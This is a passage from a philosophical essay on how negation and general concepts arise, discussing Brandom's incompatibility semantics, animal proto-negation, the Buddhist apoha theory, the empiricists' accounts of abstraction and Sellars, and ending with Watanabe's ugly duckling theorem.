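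In *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, Fermüller and Hafner (2022) give the formal definitions for sets of claims. For a single claim p, let I(p) be the set of everything incompatible with p. Then p entails q if and only if I(q) ⊆ I(p), so a stronger claim excludes more. A claim is incompatible with not-p if and only if it entails p.

So not-p is the weakest claim incompatible with p, meaning that every other claim incompatible with p entails it. Let r be any claim incompatible with p. Anything incompatible with not-p entails p, so it is incompatible with everything p is incompatible with, including r. Everything incompatible with not-p is therefore incompatible with r, which is what it means for r to entail not-p.

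Colours make a good example. Suppose a surface has the same colour all over, and people have only six claims that they can make about it:

| Claim | Incompatible with |
|---|---|
| scarlet | crimson, green, blue, not-red |
| crimson | scarlet, green, blue, not-red |
| red | green, blue, not-red |
| green | scarlet, crimson, red, blue |
| blue | scarlet, crimson, red, green |
| not-red | scarlet, crimson, red |

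Scarlet entails red, because it excludes everything that red excludes, namely green, blue and not-red. Red does not entail scarlet, because scarlet excludes crimson and red does not. Green and blue each entail not-red, because each excludes scarlet, crimson and red, which is everything that not-red excludes. But not-red entails neither green nor blue, because green excludes blue, blue excludes green, and not-red excludes neither. Someone who learns only that the surface is not red has learned something, but less than someone who learns that it is green.

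If we take "blue" out of this language, "green" and "not-red" exclude exactly the same claims. They then entail each other, and on Brandom's theory they have the same content. So a language needs at least one more alternative before a claim's negation can differ in content from a contrary of that claim. This is a problem for anyone interpreting a device with only two responses. Even if we granted that its responses were claims, how they exclude each other could not show whether one of them meant *green* or *not red*.

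### Responses that cannot occur together

Two responses may also exclude each other because they cannot physically occur together. The gate above the belt can't be open and shut at once, and an engineer can wire two bulbs so that only one is ever on. This has little to do with whether two claims are incompatible. Nobody can say "red" and "scarlet" at the same instant, yet something can be both. And a man can believe that his dentist appointment is on Tuesday and also, because of a different diary, that it is on Wednesday, though he ought to give up at least one of these beliefs.

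In *Towards an Analytic Pragmatism*, the workshop proceedings edited by Amoretti, Penco and Pitto (2009), Daniele Porello borrows an example from the logician Jean-Yves Girard. If I put a coin in a drinks machine, I can get a coffee, and if I put a coin in, I can get a tea. It doesn't follow that one coin will get me both. But on Brandom's definition of entailment, a claim that entails B and also entails C always entails B and C together. Porello concludes that incompatibility cannot capture some good reasoning about causes. The example also shows why we shouldn't think of a claim's consequences as outputs of a machine, since getting one output can use up the coin needed for another, but drawing one consequence doesn't use up the claim.

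People can even hold incompatible claims without being able to notice it. Suppose a woman says that the mushroom in her basket is a death cap and that it is safe to eat. She sees no conflict because she doesn't know that death caps are poisonous. Others will say that she has committed herself to the mushroom's being poisonous, which is incompatible with its being safe. Edgar Andrade-Lotero and Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in the same proceedings, discuss cases with this structure and ask how many other people must attribute a commitment to a speaker before she really has it. They point out that Brandom doesn't say whether it takes half of them, most of them, or only the relevant ones.

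Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes also found a difficulty in the theory itself. Brandom distinguishes incompatibility entailment from two weaker relations: one that passes on commitment, as deduction does, and one that passes on only entitlement, as induction does. They prove that, on assumptions Brandom seems to share, all three relations are the same. Suppose that anyone entitled to say "The sky is full of black clouds" is entitled to say "It will rain". Commitment to "It will stay dry" rules out entitlement to the claim about rain, so it must also rule out entitlement to the claim about the clouds. Brandom assumes that incompatibility is symmetric, so black clouds would then be incompatible with a dry day, which they plainly are not. He could reply that the clouds entitle people to expect rain only until there is reason to think otherwise, but the formal definition would have to allow for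 this.

The part of the system that deals with necessity and possibility also needed repair. *Modality in Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* reports that this part, as Brandom first defined it, collapses into ordinary propositional logic, and repairs it with the standard apparatus of possible worlds. The colour example doesn't depend on this part.

### Does incompatibility presuppose negation?

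"Incompatible" looks like a negative word, and if it means "cannot both be true", explaining "not" by incompatibility is circular. Nils Kürbis considers this objection in the proceedings from Amoretti and colleagues and notes that a theorist can avoid the circle by treating incompatibility as a primitive, an undefined term. He thinks this only moves the problem, because we understand incompatibility less well than we understand "not".

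Kürbis argues that any claim that could be true should be compatible with itself, so incompatibility must be stronger than "not both p and q", the nearest thing to it in ordinary logic. If we put p in both places, we get "not both p and p", which means "not p". Every false claim would then be incompatible with itself, even one that merely happens to be false. Kürbis also argues that Brandom's attempts to say what incompatibility is are inconsistent with one another.

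Kürbis's deeper objection concerns which pairs of claims count as excluding each other. He jokes that "Beetroots are revolting" and "Scotch is disgusting" can't both be true, because the first is obviously true and the second false. But they don't exclude each other the way "red" and "green" do, and the difference lies in what the sentences mean. A theorist who wants to define negation for every sentence people might add to a language needs a general method for picking out the right pairs, and a general method has to ignore what particular sentences mean. Kürbis sees only one solution, which is to say that red and green exclude each other because what is green is *not* red, but that explanation already uses negation.

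How much this matters depends on what one wants from the theory. Kürbis is addressing logicians who hoped that a definition of negation would settle which logical laws it obeys, which it doesn't seem to have done. Brandom ends up with classical logic, while Neil Tennant starts from a very similar notion of incompatibility and arrives at a version of intuitionistic logic, in which "p or not-p" is not a law. In *An Argument for Minimal Logic*, Kürbis (2019) argues that if a primitive incompatibility in the world does explain negation, the right logic is minimal logic, which is weaker still because a contradiction doesn't entail every other claim.

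We need less than these logicians do if we only want to know what a sorter can do. Masi complains that people in this area often confuse the analysis of what negation means, the conditions for having the notion, and the psychology of how people acquire it. A child can learn to drop "red" when she accepts "green" before she has a word for "not". She learns which colours exclude which as she learns the colours, so she doesn't need Kürbis's general method. We may be unable to describe her ability without using the word "not", but I see no more reason to credit her with negation on that account than to credit a planet with geometry because astronomers use it to describe an orbit.

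Incompatibility also helps with what Kürbis calls the problem of negative truth. If everything in the world is positive, it is hard to see what makes a negative claim true. One answer is that "The tomato is not red" is true because the tomato is green, and being green is incompatible with being red. This works less well for "There is no tomato on the belt", because neither a spanner nor anything else on the belt excludes a tomato.

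### Rejection as a starting point

Huw Price and Ian Rumfitt hold that rejecting a claim is as basic as asserting one, and they explain negation in terms of rejection. Negation lets us express a rejection as an assertion, and a person may assert not-p exactly when she may reject p. Frege had thought a separate act of rejection superfluous, because anyone who wants to reject p can assert not-p.

This view is compatible with the point about the foreman's order. Price and Rumfitt can say that rejection explains the content of "It is not red", and that this content can be part of a larger sentence, like any other content. The view would fail if it identified "not" with the act of rejecting, because nobody rejects anything in an "if" clause.

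Incurvati and Sbardolini describe how such a device might have begun. Suppose a speaker can signal where food is, and her listener can accept or reject what she signals. She would benefit from a marker that makes him accept a signal exactly when he would reject it unmarked. She could then say "Food is not there" when he would reject anything else she could say. They admit that this is far from the full combinatorial power of negation. As evidence for an in-between stage, they point to languages with markers of denial that attach to sentences but do not combine freely with other words.

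Taking rejection as basic doesn't remove the need for incompatibility. Price himself holds that it is appropriate to deny p when one believes another claim q and takes the two to be incompatible. Kürbis notes that Price and Rumfitt also both rely on an incompatibility between asserting and rejecting, because nobody should do both to the same claim. A machine with a "yes" button and a "no" button does not yet accept or reject anything. To do so, it would have to treat pressing both for the same claim as a mistake. A catch that stops anyone from pressing both would prevent the mistake without making the machine treat it as one.

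### Proto-negation

Some animals seem to reason in ways that call for a "not", although they have no word for it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez explains this with what he calls proto-negation. In an example that Morales Ladrón de Guevara discusses, an animal wants to know whether a waterhole is safe. It could reason that if the lion is there, the gazelle is not there; the gazelle is there; so the lion is not there. On Bermúdez's account, the animal can reach this conclusion without negation by using the contraries "present" and "absent" in place of "there" and "not there".

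Bermúdez treats *absent* as a concept in its own right, like *present*, so the animal doesn't form either thought by applying an operator to the other. He also suggests the pairs danger and safety, and visible and invisible. On his account, the animal has to reason in accordance with the fact that nothing is both present and absent, but it doesn't need the concept of a contrary, much as someone can count without mastering the concept of number.

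Morales Ladrón de Guevara asks how one could draw the fact that a boy is not swimming. One could draw him swimming and put a bar across the picture, but the bar would be a symbol, like the bar on the park sign that puzzled Brandom's son. One could instead draw him standing beside the water. That picture has no symbol for "not", but it shows only one of many ways of not swimming, and a viewer might not realise that it is about swimming.

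Bermúdez has a general reason for denying that animals have the real negation operator. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a book extract published by the Julian Jaynes Society, he argues that a creature can think about a thought only if the thought's vehicle is a sentence of a public language. If negating a thought meant thinking about it and judging it false, an animal without language could not negate anything. But negation probably does not require this. The packer who thinks that a tomato is not red is thinking about the tomato, and she need not be thinking about a thought.

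Ruth Millikan objects that Bermúdez's choice of contraries makes it look as if he has explained negation, as Morales Ladrón de Guevara reports. Whatever isn't present is absent, so that pair leaves no third possibility. Colours would have worked less well for him, because a thing that isn't black need not be white. The colour table supports her, because "green" could stand in for "not-red" only in the language that had no word for blue. An animal's contraries can likewise stand in for negation only where there is no third possibility.

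Morales Ladrón de Guevara worries instead that *absent* may itself be a negation, since "The lion is absent" seems to mean no more than "There is no lion". He also doubts that many animals can represent absence. Twelve-month-old human infants pointed to where something they wanted had been, while chimpanzees in the same kind of study did not, even when they wanted the thing badly. He allows that this isn't conclusive, since the chimpanzees might be able to represent absent objects but lack the mental resources the task demands. Experimenters have also tested reasoning about absence more directly, with food hidden in cups.

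He prefers to explain animal negation by a clash between what an animal expects and what it finds. In one experiment, a researcher put a piece of apple into a container while rhesus monkeys watched, then secretly swapped it for coconut. The monkeys that tasted coconut examined the fruit and the container for more than twice as long as monkeys that found what they expected. On his interpretation, the monkey compares two positive representations, apple and coconut, and needs no representation of absence.

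This avoids the trouble with *absent*, but surprise alone is weak evidence of even a primitive negation, because an engineer could build a circuit that sounds a buzzer whenever two inputs differ. A monkey that stops treating the fruit as apple, and looks again for the piece it saw, does something more like giving up a claim. But this response would still depend on the monkey having tasted coconut. An animal that reasoned only with contraries could decide that the shape in the long grass was a gazelle, and so stop fearing a lion, but it could not think that the shape was not a lion while leaving open what it was.

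## Concepts formed by exclusion: the Buddhist apoha theory

Around 500 CE, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dignāga proposed that a word gets its meaning by exclusion (*apoha* in Sanskrit) of what is other, so that "cow" means roughly "not a non-cow". This nearly reverses the natural assumption that people first have the concept *cow* and then form *not cow* from it. About a century later, Dharmakīrti turned this theory of words into an account of how creatures come to have general concepts. His version became the standard one (Prueitt 2023, *Apoha*), and Buddhists and their rivals argued about it for centuries.

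Dignāga and Dharmakīrti wanted to explain how one word can apply to many things that share no common nature. Realists say that all cows share cowness. Dignāga and Dharmakīrti answered that only particulars are real, and that each is unique and lasts only a moment. Dharmakīrti also held that whatever is real has effects, and that cowness has none. Non-cows include horses, pots and clouds, and nobody supposes that these share a nature of non-cowness. If "cow" only separates some animals from non-cows, the argument goes, those animals needn't share a nature either. This conclusion doesn't follow, because excluding things that have little in common can leave things that do share a nature. Things that aren't made of copper have little in common, for example, but everything left when we exclude them is made of copper.

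Dignāga was especially interested in inference. A woman who knows that something is an oak can infer that it is a tree, because she has heard people call the same thing both "oak" and "tree", and has never come across an oak that they couldn't call a tree. She can also infer that it is not a maple, because no competent speaker has literally called one thing both an oak and a maple. "Oak" therefore excludes maples as well as everything that "tree" excludes. This is close to Brandom's definition of entailment. But Dignāga takes for granted that speakers can already sort oaks from maples. In a review of the essay collection *Apoha: Buddhist Nominalism and Human Cognition* (2011), Tuske reports that Tom Tillemans, one of its editors, calls this approach "top-down". Dharmakīrti's approach is "bottom-up", because it follows a chain of causes from particulars to thoughts and words.

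### Seeing blue

Dignāga and Dharmakīrti also held that perception is free of concepts. Dignāga repeated a formula from earlier Buddhist scholars, that visual awareness grasps blue but not "this is blue". Only the mind can grasp "this is blue", by connecting what the eye took in with the name.

Thompson (2023), in *What's in a Concept?*, describes the trouble this formula caused. Visual awareness must already distinguish blue from yellow, or the mind could not tell which name to apply. The scholars therefore conceded that visual awareness involves a rudimentary form of *vikalpa* (translated as "concept", "discrimination" or "imagination"), but they still described it as free of *vikalpa*. Vasubandhu defended this by noting that people say a horse with only one foot has no feet. Thompson replies that we still need to know how sensing and thinking together produce the recognition that something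 is blue.

### From different things to one judgement

Dharmakīrti's best-known example is several plants that reduce fever. The plants are otherwise unlike, and they don't all work in the same way. People care about the effect, so they ignore the differences and use one word for all the plants. According to Dharmakīrti, the plants share only their difference from things that do not reduce fever, not an additional property of fever-reducingness.

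A realist could object that the plants do share a property, the power to reduce fever. Dharmakīrti would answer that each plant has its own power and that even two reductions of fever are different events. This answer is consistent, but it means that a shared effect isn't enough to explain why we group the plants. He also has to explain why we take the effects to be the same.

He does so with a causal account, which Thompson sets out for the judgement "this is blue":

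1. A particular object comes into contact with the eye.
2. A moment later, this contact causes a mental image that has the object's form. The image is itself a unique particular.
3. The image activates an imprint, which is a trace left by an earlier experience. Together with the person's interests and expectations, the imprint causes her to judge "this is blue", and so to take what she sees now to be the same as what she saw before.

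Only the judgement involves a concept. In making it, she overlooks how the present image differs from earlier ones. These images share only their difference from the images that do not activate the imprint. No image can occur twice, but any number of images can share this difference, which is how the concept becomes general.

Everything differs from everything else, so there are countless ways to group any thing. Which one a creature uses depends on its habits and goals. Dharmakīrti remarks that a man who sees his father approaching thinks "My father is coming", even if his father is also his teacher. A dead body in a graveyard reminds an ascetic of mortality, but a dog sees it as food. Both classifications can be correct, because a classification is correct if it helps the creature achieve its goal. Prueitt explains that "food" is the right judgement if eating the body nourishes the dog.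 Strictly speaking, every such judgement is also an error because it treats different things as the same, but some of these errors still guide action well.

This gives the dog his own standard for mistakes. He fails by that standard if he swallows a plastic bone, whereas when Brandom's parrot mislabels a green cushion, it is wrong only by its trainer's standard.

If two images count as the same because they cause the same judgement, what makes the judgements the same? Judgements are particulars too, so this threatens a regress. Dharmakīrti answers that judgements don't need a common effect, because each presents its content as no different from the earlier one. The regress can reasonably stop there, since a woman who takes this blue to be the same as yesterday's has already connected the two, and nobody needs to compare her judgement with anything else. But this doesn't explain why today's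 image activated that imprint and not another. Dharmakīrti can say only that particulars naturally affect us in this way, given our bodies and our past. Thompson offers a modern parallel: many physically different mixtures of light look blue to us because of how our visual system works.

### The charge of circularity

Uddyotakara, a sixth-century philosopher of the rival Nyāya school, accused Dignāga of arguing in a circle. Kumārila, a philosopher of another Hindu school, refined the charge in the seventh century. To understand "cow" as "not a non-cow", a person must understand "non-cow". But a non-cow is anything that isn't a cow, so she must already understand "cow" and doesn't need the exclusion.

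Kumārila also took exclusions to be mere absences. He argued that since nothing distinguishes one absence from another, all words would mean the same thing. *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, a translation of a later Buddhist work, quotes a further dilemma from him. In the apoha theory, "cow" expresses the negation of *non-cow*, which is itself a negation. If the two negations differ, then *cow* is something positive, and if they don't, then a cow is a non-cow.

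Dharmakīrti can answer both arguments because, on his account, a concept includes an image as well as an absence, and a person's image of a cow differs from her image of a horse. According to *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy*, a critic named Mādhava asked how we can also recognise a cow by its dewlap, the fold of skin under its neck, if the absence of *non-cow* is what makes us recognise it. The image helps here too, because it can include the dewlap. But including an image makes the theory less negative than "not a non-cow" suggests.

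The circle itself needs a different answer, and *Breaking the Circle* (Hugon 2009) distinguishes two. Dharmakīrti concedes that a positive understanding of cows comes first and that people derive the idea of a non-cow from it by contrast. The causal account suggests how someone could reach that understanding without already having the concept, so this concession need not mean giving in to Kumārila. Suppose a girl has seen one cow. When she sees another, her image of it activates the imprint left by the first, but her image of a horse does not. This first sorting depends only on a causal capacity, so she doesn't need a concept of non-cows to do it. She can learn to think of the horse as a non-cow later.

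This removes the circularity, but "not a non-cow" no longer explains how the girl forms the group. She groups the cows because of how they affect her, and the phrase only describes the resulting group.

The thirteenth-century Tibetan scholar Sa skya Paṇḍita held that a person understands *cow* and *non-cow* together, with neither coming first. The Indian Buddhist Ratnakīrti had held something similar two centuries earlier, according to *The theory of meaning in buddhist logicians*. This is plausible in one way, since drawing a circle creates an inside and an outside at the same time. But it doesn't explain why we draw the boundary where we do, and for that we seem to need Dharmakīrti's causes again.

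### Two kinds of "not"

Critics also objected that two negations cancel in classical logic, so "not a non-cow" would just mean "cow" and the theory would explain nothing. Mark Siderits, another editor of the 2011 collection, bases his reply on a distinction in Sanskrit grammar between two kinds of negation. *Paryudāsa* attaches to a noun or adjective, as "un-" attaches to "kind", while *prasajya-pratiṣedha* negates a whole sentence. *Apoha And Pratibha* lists several translations of these terms, including B. K. Matilal's "nominally bound" and "verbally bound" negation.

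The two kinds of negation need not cancel when a sentence combines them. A man who is not unkind isn't necessarily kind, because he may be neither. On this reply, "not a non-cow" likewise uses one negation of each kind, so it does not mean the same as "cow".

The British philosopher Bob Hale used the example to object to the theory. Let D be a group of people, K the kind ones and U the unkind ones. The people who are not unkind form D \ U, which contains K but also everyone who is neither kind nor unkind, so "not unkind" picks out too many people. It would pick out exactly K only if everyone in D were either kind or unkind, but then the two negations *would* cancel. Tuske considers this objection devastating for the top-down version of the theory.

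A defender could perhaps accept that "cow" and "not a non-cow" apply to the same animals but say they differ in meaning. Realists think "cow" stands for a shared nature, and a speaker who says "not a non-cow" does not commit herself to one. This might save the theory as an alternative to realism. But it wouldn't remove the circularity, because this difference in meaning doesn't help someone who can't yet tell a cow from a horse.

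Hale also doubts that exclusion can take us from a particular to anything general. Everything except Plato is a non-Plato, and these things have nothing in common, but only Plato is not a non-Plato. In symbols, if x is non-n whenever x ≠ n, then x is not non-n only when x = n. Tuske suspects that Dharmakīrti has the same problem, since if "red" names a single sensation, then "not non-red" applies to that sensation alone. Dharmakīrti seems to escape the problem because he excludes only what fails to activate the original sensation's imprint, and many sensations can activate it. Again, though, the imprint mostly determines which sensations are grouped together, and the negation adds little.

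### Concepts or only discrimination?

Whether Dharmakīrti has explained concepts depends partly on what counts as one. Thompson uses "discrimination" to mean detecting differences between stimuli, which is narrower than reliable sorting in general. Psychologists measure this by the smallest change that a person notices at least half the time. A person may see that two paint chips side by side are slightly different blues, but be unable to say which one she is looking at when she sees one alone. To recognise the shade, she needs a category that she can apply again. Many theorists hold that to have a concept, she must also keep information about the category in long-term memory, use that information in reasoning and planning, and be able to combine the concept with others.

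On Thompson's reading, Dharmakīrti holds that seeing this blue is nonconceptual, but recognising it *as* blue requires a concept. The mental representation doesn't have to be a word, only "fit to be associated with words", so Dharmakīrti's commentators inferred that infants and animals have concepts. Thompson calls this kind of recognition "proto-conceptual" because he thinks it is necessary for having concepts but may not be sufficient.

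Chaturvedi (2018), in *Concepts, Attention, and the Contents of Conscious Visual Experience*, warns that if telling Fs from non-Fs were enough for having a concept of F, nonconceptual perception would be impossible by definition. Dharmakīrti's theory avoids this result because it allows that people can see shades they could not recognise again.

It is less clear that Dharmakīrti's account rules out machines. If exclusion only meant treating different things alike, rusting iron would qualify, because it reacts in the same way to damp days that differ. Dharmakīrti requires more, including memory, expectations and a goal that the classification serves. But an engineer could build a robot that stores a trace of each camera image, matches new images to old ones and uses the match to find its charger. The robot would meet most of these conditions, and perhaps all if a camera image can count as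 a mental image. The causal account therefore explains a sophisticated kind of sorting, but it does not show that a system that sorts this way understands what it sorts.

By Brandom's standard, a classification must have consequences for whoever makes it. The classifications Dharmakīrti describes have practical consequences, as when the dog takes the body for food and eats it. They might also support further judgements, as "oak" supports "tree" for Dignāga, but imprints alone don't explain how a creature comes to use one judgement as a reason for another. Exclusion by itself also doesn't give a creature the concept *not*. In Prueitt's retelling of the graveyard example, the dog ignores firewood stacked beside the body. The dog has excluded the wood in Dharmakīrti's sense, but need not have judged that the wood isn't food.

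## General terms abstracted from sensations

Dharmakīrti explained general concepts by images, traces and goals. The British empiricists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries started from sensations, and relied on similarity where he relied on exclusion. Brandom reconstructs their account in roughly these steps:

1. A stimulus puts a creature in a sentient state, such as a sensation of one exact shade of crimson.
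2. The felt character of the state makes it one of a kind. Another sensation of that shade belongs to the same kind, and a sensation of scarlet doesn't.
3. The creature perceives that some of these kinds are similar. It groups crimson and scarlet together as red, and red and green together as colours. These higher kinds serve as its general terms.

This account would explain what rusting iron lacks, because iron feels nothing. But Brandom points out that grouping things by similarity, as the creature does in step 3, is itself a kind of classifying. To explain what classifying is, we would still need to explain how the creature does this.

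### Locke on leaving out differences

Locke argues in *Of Discerning, and other operations of the Mind*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), that there would be no end of names if every particular idea had its own. The mind avoids this by abstraction. Suppose a man saw milk yesterday and sees chalk or snow today. He can consider the colour apart from the time, the place and everything else that came with it. He lets this one appearance represent everything of its kind and calls it "whiteness". He keeps it as a pattern and classifies things as white if they match it.

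In Book III of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Locke describes how a child forms general ideas. Her first ideas are of particular people, such as her nurse and her mother. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities. She leaves out what is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary and Jane, keeps what they have in common, and calls the result "man". She gets "animal" by leaving out the human shape and some other properties, keeping only a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion. If she leaves out sense and motion too, she has the idea of a living thing. Locke stresses that she makes nothing new, because each more general idea is part of a less general one.

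Locke says that people often learn words before they have the ideas, and then speak as parrots do. He calls a word with no constant connection to an idea "insignificant noise". He and Brandom agree that the parrot doesn't understand "red", but Locke thinks the parrot has no idea behind the word, whereas Brandom thinks the word has no consequences for the parrot. A parrot that had sensations of red and had abstracted an idea from them would meet Locke's standard for understanding the word.

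Locke was sure that no animal had formed general ideas by abstraction. His evidence was that animals use no general signs, even though some can pronounce words and so have the organs for it. He allowed that they reason about particular things, but he suspected that they sort by simpler means than we suppose. He had heard that a bitch will nurse fox cubs in place of her puppies once the cubs have sucked long enough for her milk to pass through them. If so, she might be guided by a single cue, perhaps a smell, rather than by the complex idea of her young that an onlooker would credit her with.

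### Berkeley and Hume on general ideas

Locke thought that some general ideas were hard to form. The general idea of a triangle, for example, must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), reported that he couldn't form any such idea. He could imagine a man with two heads, or a hand separated from its body, because these parts could exist separately. But any hand he imagined had some particular shape and colour. He asked his readers to check whether they could form the kind of idea Locke described.

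Berkeley also doubted that ordinary speech needs abstract ideas. If they take as much effort as Locke says, people must make that effort in childhood, since no adult remembers it. He found it hard to believe that two children couldn't chatter about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". This also undermines Locke's evidence about animals, because if people can use general words without abstract ideas, using those words doesn't show that people have them.

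Berkeley accepted that ideas can be general. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws a black line an inch long. This line is a particular, but it represents all lines, so whatever she proves about it holds for them as well. Berkeley explains how she can know this with the example of a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Even if she uses a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, she never mentions the right angle or the equal sides in the proof, so it would have worked just as well without them. In a later addition, he conceded that someone can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles.

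Berkeley's objection is strongest if ideas are like pictures. A picture of a triangle must show particular angles, but the description "a flat figure with three straight sides" doesn't specify any. Locke could avoid the impossible triangle by making general ideas more like descriptions, but then he could no longer get them just by isolating part of a sensation. Berkeley's own solution also has a drawback. He says the geometer's triangle is general because of how she reasons with it, so a creature that had the same image but drew no conclusions from it would not have a general idea. This view is closer to Sellars and Brandom than to step 3.

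Hume took up Berkeley's view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume’s Treatise*, he asked whether an idea that refers to many objects must be a special, reduced kind of idea or can be an ordinary particular one. Hume held that the image in the mind is always of a particular object, though we use it in reasoning as if it were universal. When we notice that several objects resemble one another, we apply the same name to all of them, whatever their differences. Once this becomes a habit, hearing the name brings one of the objects to mind, and we are ready to think of others if we need them.

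Hume illustrates this readiness with someone who hears "triangle", imagines an equilateral one and says that the three angles of a triangle are always equal to each other. Triangles with unequal angles then come to mind, and she sees that she was wrong. Her idea is general because she is ready to correct it, not because it is blurred. This explains better than Locke's account how a person can think about triangles in general while imagining only one. But the habit of recalling other triangles doesn't explain how they count against what she said.

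The account now depends on resemblance. Hume denied that two things must share a separable feature to resemble each other. He noted that blue and green are both simple ideas, yet they resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do. Someone who has seen only a globe of white marble can't separate its colour from its shape. When she also sees a globe of black marble and a white cube, she finds that the white globe resembles each of them differently, and she learns to view it according to either resemblance. Picking out a quality therefore takes more than one resemblance, and Hume has to assume that she notices the right ones.

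### Awareness of exact shades

Philosophers call red a determinable, and they call crimson and scarlet determinates of red because they are more specific ways of being red. Red is also a determinate of colour. A shade so exact that it has no varieties is completely determinate.

Sellars argues that Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed only about determinables. They all asked how someone who is aware of crimson and scarlet can come to think of red, or of colour in general, but they assumed that she is aware of crimson simply by having the sensation. Crimson is already a sort, however, since many sensations and many curtains can be crimson. Steps 1 and 2 therefore involve an ability to classify that none of the three philosophers explains.

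Sellars reads Locke as holding that a specific idea is a general one with something added, so if the general idea is A, the specific one is *A and B*. This works for "bachelor", which adds "unmarried" to "man", but not for crimson, because the only thing we could add to red to get crimson is being crimson. Peter Geach used a similar point against abstraction in *Mental Acts* (1957). A red thing doesn't have one feature that makes it red and another that makes it coloured, so nobody can form the concept *coloured* by attending to the second and ignoring the first.

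Sellars suggests that Locke would have done better to combine the species of triangle with "or". The idea of a triangle could then be the idea of being *scalene or isosceles*, where isosceles triangles include equilateral ones. This idea covers every triangle without contradiction. Locke assumed that the species had to be combined with "and", but nothing can be both scalene and isosceles. Similarly, the idea of red might be the idea of being crimson or scarlet or any other red. But a creature would then need "or" before it could have its first general term.

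Sellars considers explaining awareness of sorts by association. Suppose a girl learns to connect the word "red" with a group of red things. If she can do this only because she notices that they are red, she was aware of a sort before she learned the word. The same problem arises if she notices only that they resemble one another, because resemblance is itself something that many pairs of things share. Her learning can explain how she became aware of sorts only if the connection forms without her noticing that the things are red or that they resemble one another.

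Sellars concludes that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair", a view he calls psychological nominalism. The view doesn't imply that babies have no sensations. Sellars accepts that sensations may be essential causes of the connection between the word "red" and red things, but he thinks the word is connected with things like apples, not with private sensations of them. He also denies that he equates thinking with using words. His main claim is that nobody is aware of what he calls logical space, the structure of particulars, kinds and facts, before learning a language. He therefore objects to our tendency to picture a child learning to talk as someone like ourselves in a strange forest on a dark night, because this assumes that she is already vaguely aware of that structure.

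Association alone is not enough for Sellars either. He thinks the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price was right to criticise what Price called the "thermometer view", the theory that "red" means red because it has the grammar of a predicate and people use it in response to red things. Sellars says that knowing what redness is requires a great deal of further knowledge, including knowledge that the empiricists thought had nothing to do with having the concept.

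Sellars's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that sensations come with their sorts already noticed, but it doesn't yet show that awareness of sorts requires language. In Dharmakīrti's account, today's image of blue activates an imprint without anyone first noticing a resemblance, so the account seems to escape Sellars's argument. It also allows the resulting judgement to occur without words. Sellars could reply that nothing follows from such a judgement for the creature that makes it. But that would mean the creature lacks inference, and we would need a separate argument that inference requires a language.

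### "Not" and "or"

Abstraction can only give a creature concepts of what it finds in experience. Geach argued that nothing in experience could suitably be labelled "not" or "or". We can see a tomato and a pear on a table, but we can't see anything that is a tomato or a pear without being one of them in particular. A green tomato and an empty plate don't look alike in any way that we could attend to and call "not red". This matters for the rest of the account if the concept of a triangle or of red has an "or" in it, as Sellars suggests.

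An empiricist can look to inner experience instead. In *Thinking and Experience* (1953), Price proposed that "not" is based on disappointed expectation. Suppose a dog hears a key in the lock and runs to the door expecting its owner, but a plumber comes in. The dog's experience differs from that of a dog that was expecting a plumber, even though it doesn't see an absence of its owner. Bertrand Russell had similarly connected "or" with hesitation, as when someone at a fork in the road is inclined to go both ways.

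Price is right that expectation can make an absence matter to an animal that has no word for it. But it is hard to get from this to the concept of *not*. The dog might feel the same disappointment when its owner isn't at the door as when its bowl isn't full. For the feeling to give it the thought that its owner isn't there, the dog must connect the feeling with the owner it expected and take the owner to be missing, which the feeling alone doesn't do. People also use "not" when they have no expectation that could be disappointed, as the foreman did when he gave his order before the first tomato arrived.

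A defender of Price could say that people first learn "not" through disappointment and later learn to use it without the feeling. This seems plausible as a history of the word, but it leaves most of what we want to explain to the later learning, when people come to apply "not" to any content at all. Sensations no longer seem to explain much at that stage.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Step 3 also assumes that some kinds really are more similar to each other than to the rest. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed that this doesn't follow from counting what things have in common. He called this result the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

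Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, illustrates the theorem with three birds in a row: a duckling, a swanlet (a young swan) and another duckling. Both ducklings are yellow and the swanlet is not, so the ducklings seem more alike. But the first duckling and the swanlet are both to the left of the second duckling, and the second duckling isn't to the left of itself. If every way of grouping the birds counts as a property, there are eight:

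| Birds in the group | A property that only they have |
|---|---|
| none | yellow and not yellow |
| first duckling | yellow and on the left |
| swanlet | not yellow |
| second duckling | not on the left |
| both ducklings | yellow |
| first duckling and swanlet | on the left |
| second duckling and swanlet | not both yellow and on the left |
| all three | yellow or on the left |

"On the left" is short for "to the left of the second duckling". The two ducklings share two properties, *yellow* and *yellow or on the left*. The first duckling and the swanlet also share two, *on the left* and *yellow or on the left*. The second duckling and the swanlet share two properties as well.

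In general, n objects can form 2ⁿ groups, because each object is either in a group or not. A group that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such groups, whichever two objects we chose. For three birds this gives 2¹ = 2. With ten birds, any two would share 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 properties.

The result depends on counting negated properties equally with the others. If we combine *yellow* and *on the left* using only "and" and "or", we get four properties: *yellow*, *on the left*, *yellow and on the left*, and *yellow or on the left*. The two ducklings still share two of these, as do the first duckling and the swanlet, but the second duckling and the swanlet share only one, so some pairs are more alike than others.

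There is no logical reason to leave out the negated properties, because which properties look negative depends on which words we start with, and logic doesn't settle that choice. "Not both yellow and on the left" doesn't look like a way in which two birds resemble each other, but it is true of the second duckling and the swanlet, and a language could have a simple word for it, say "blorn". If that language also had "on the left" but no word for yellow, the yellow birds would be those that are *not both blorn and on the left*.

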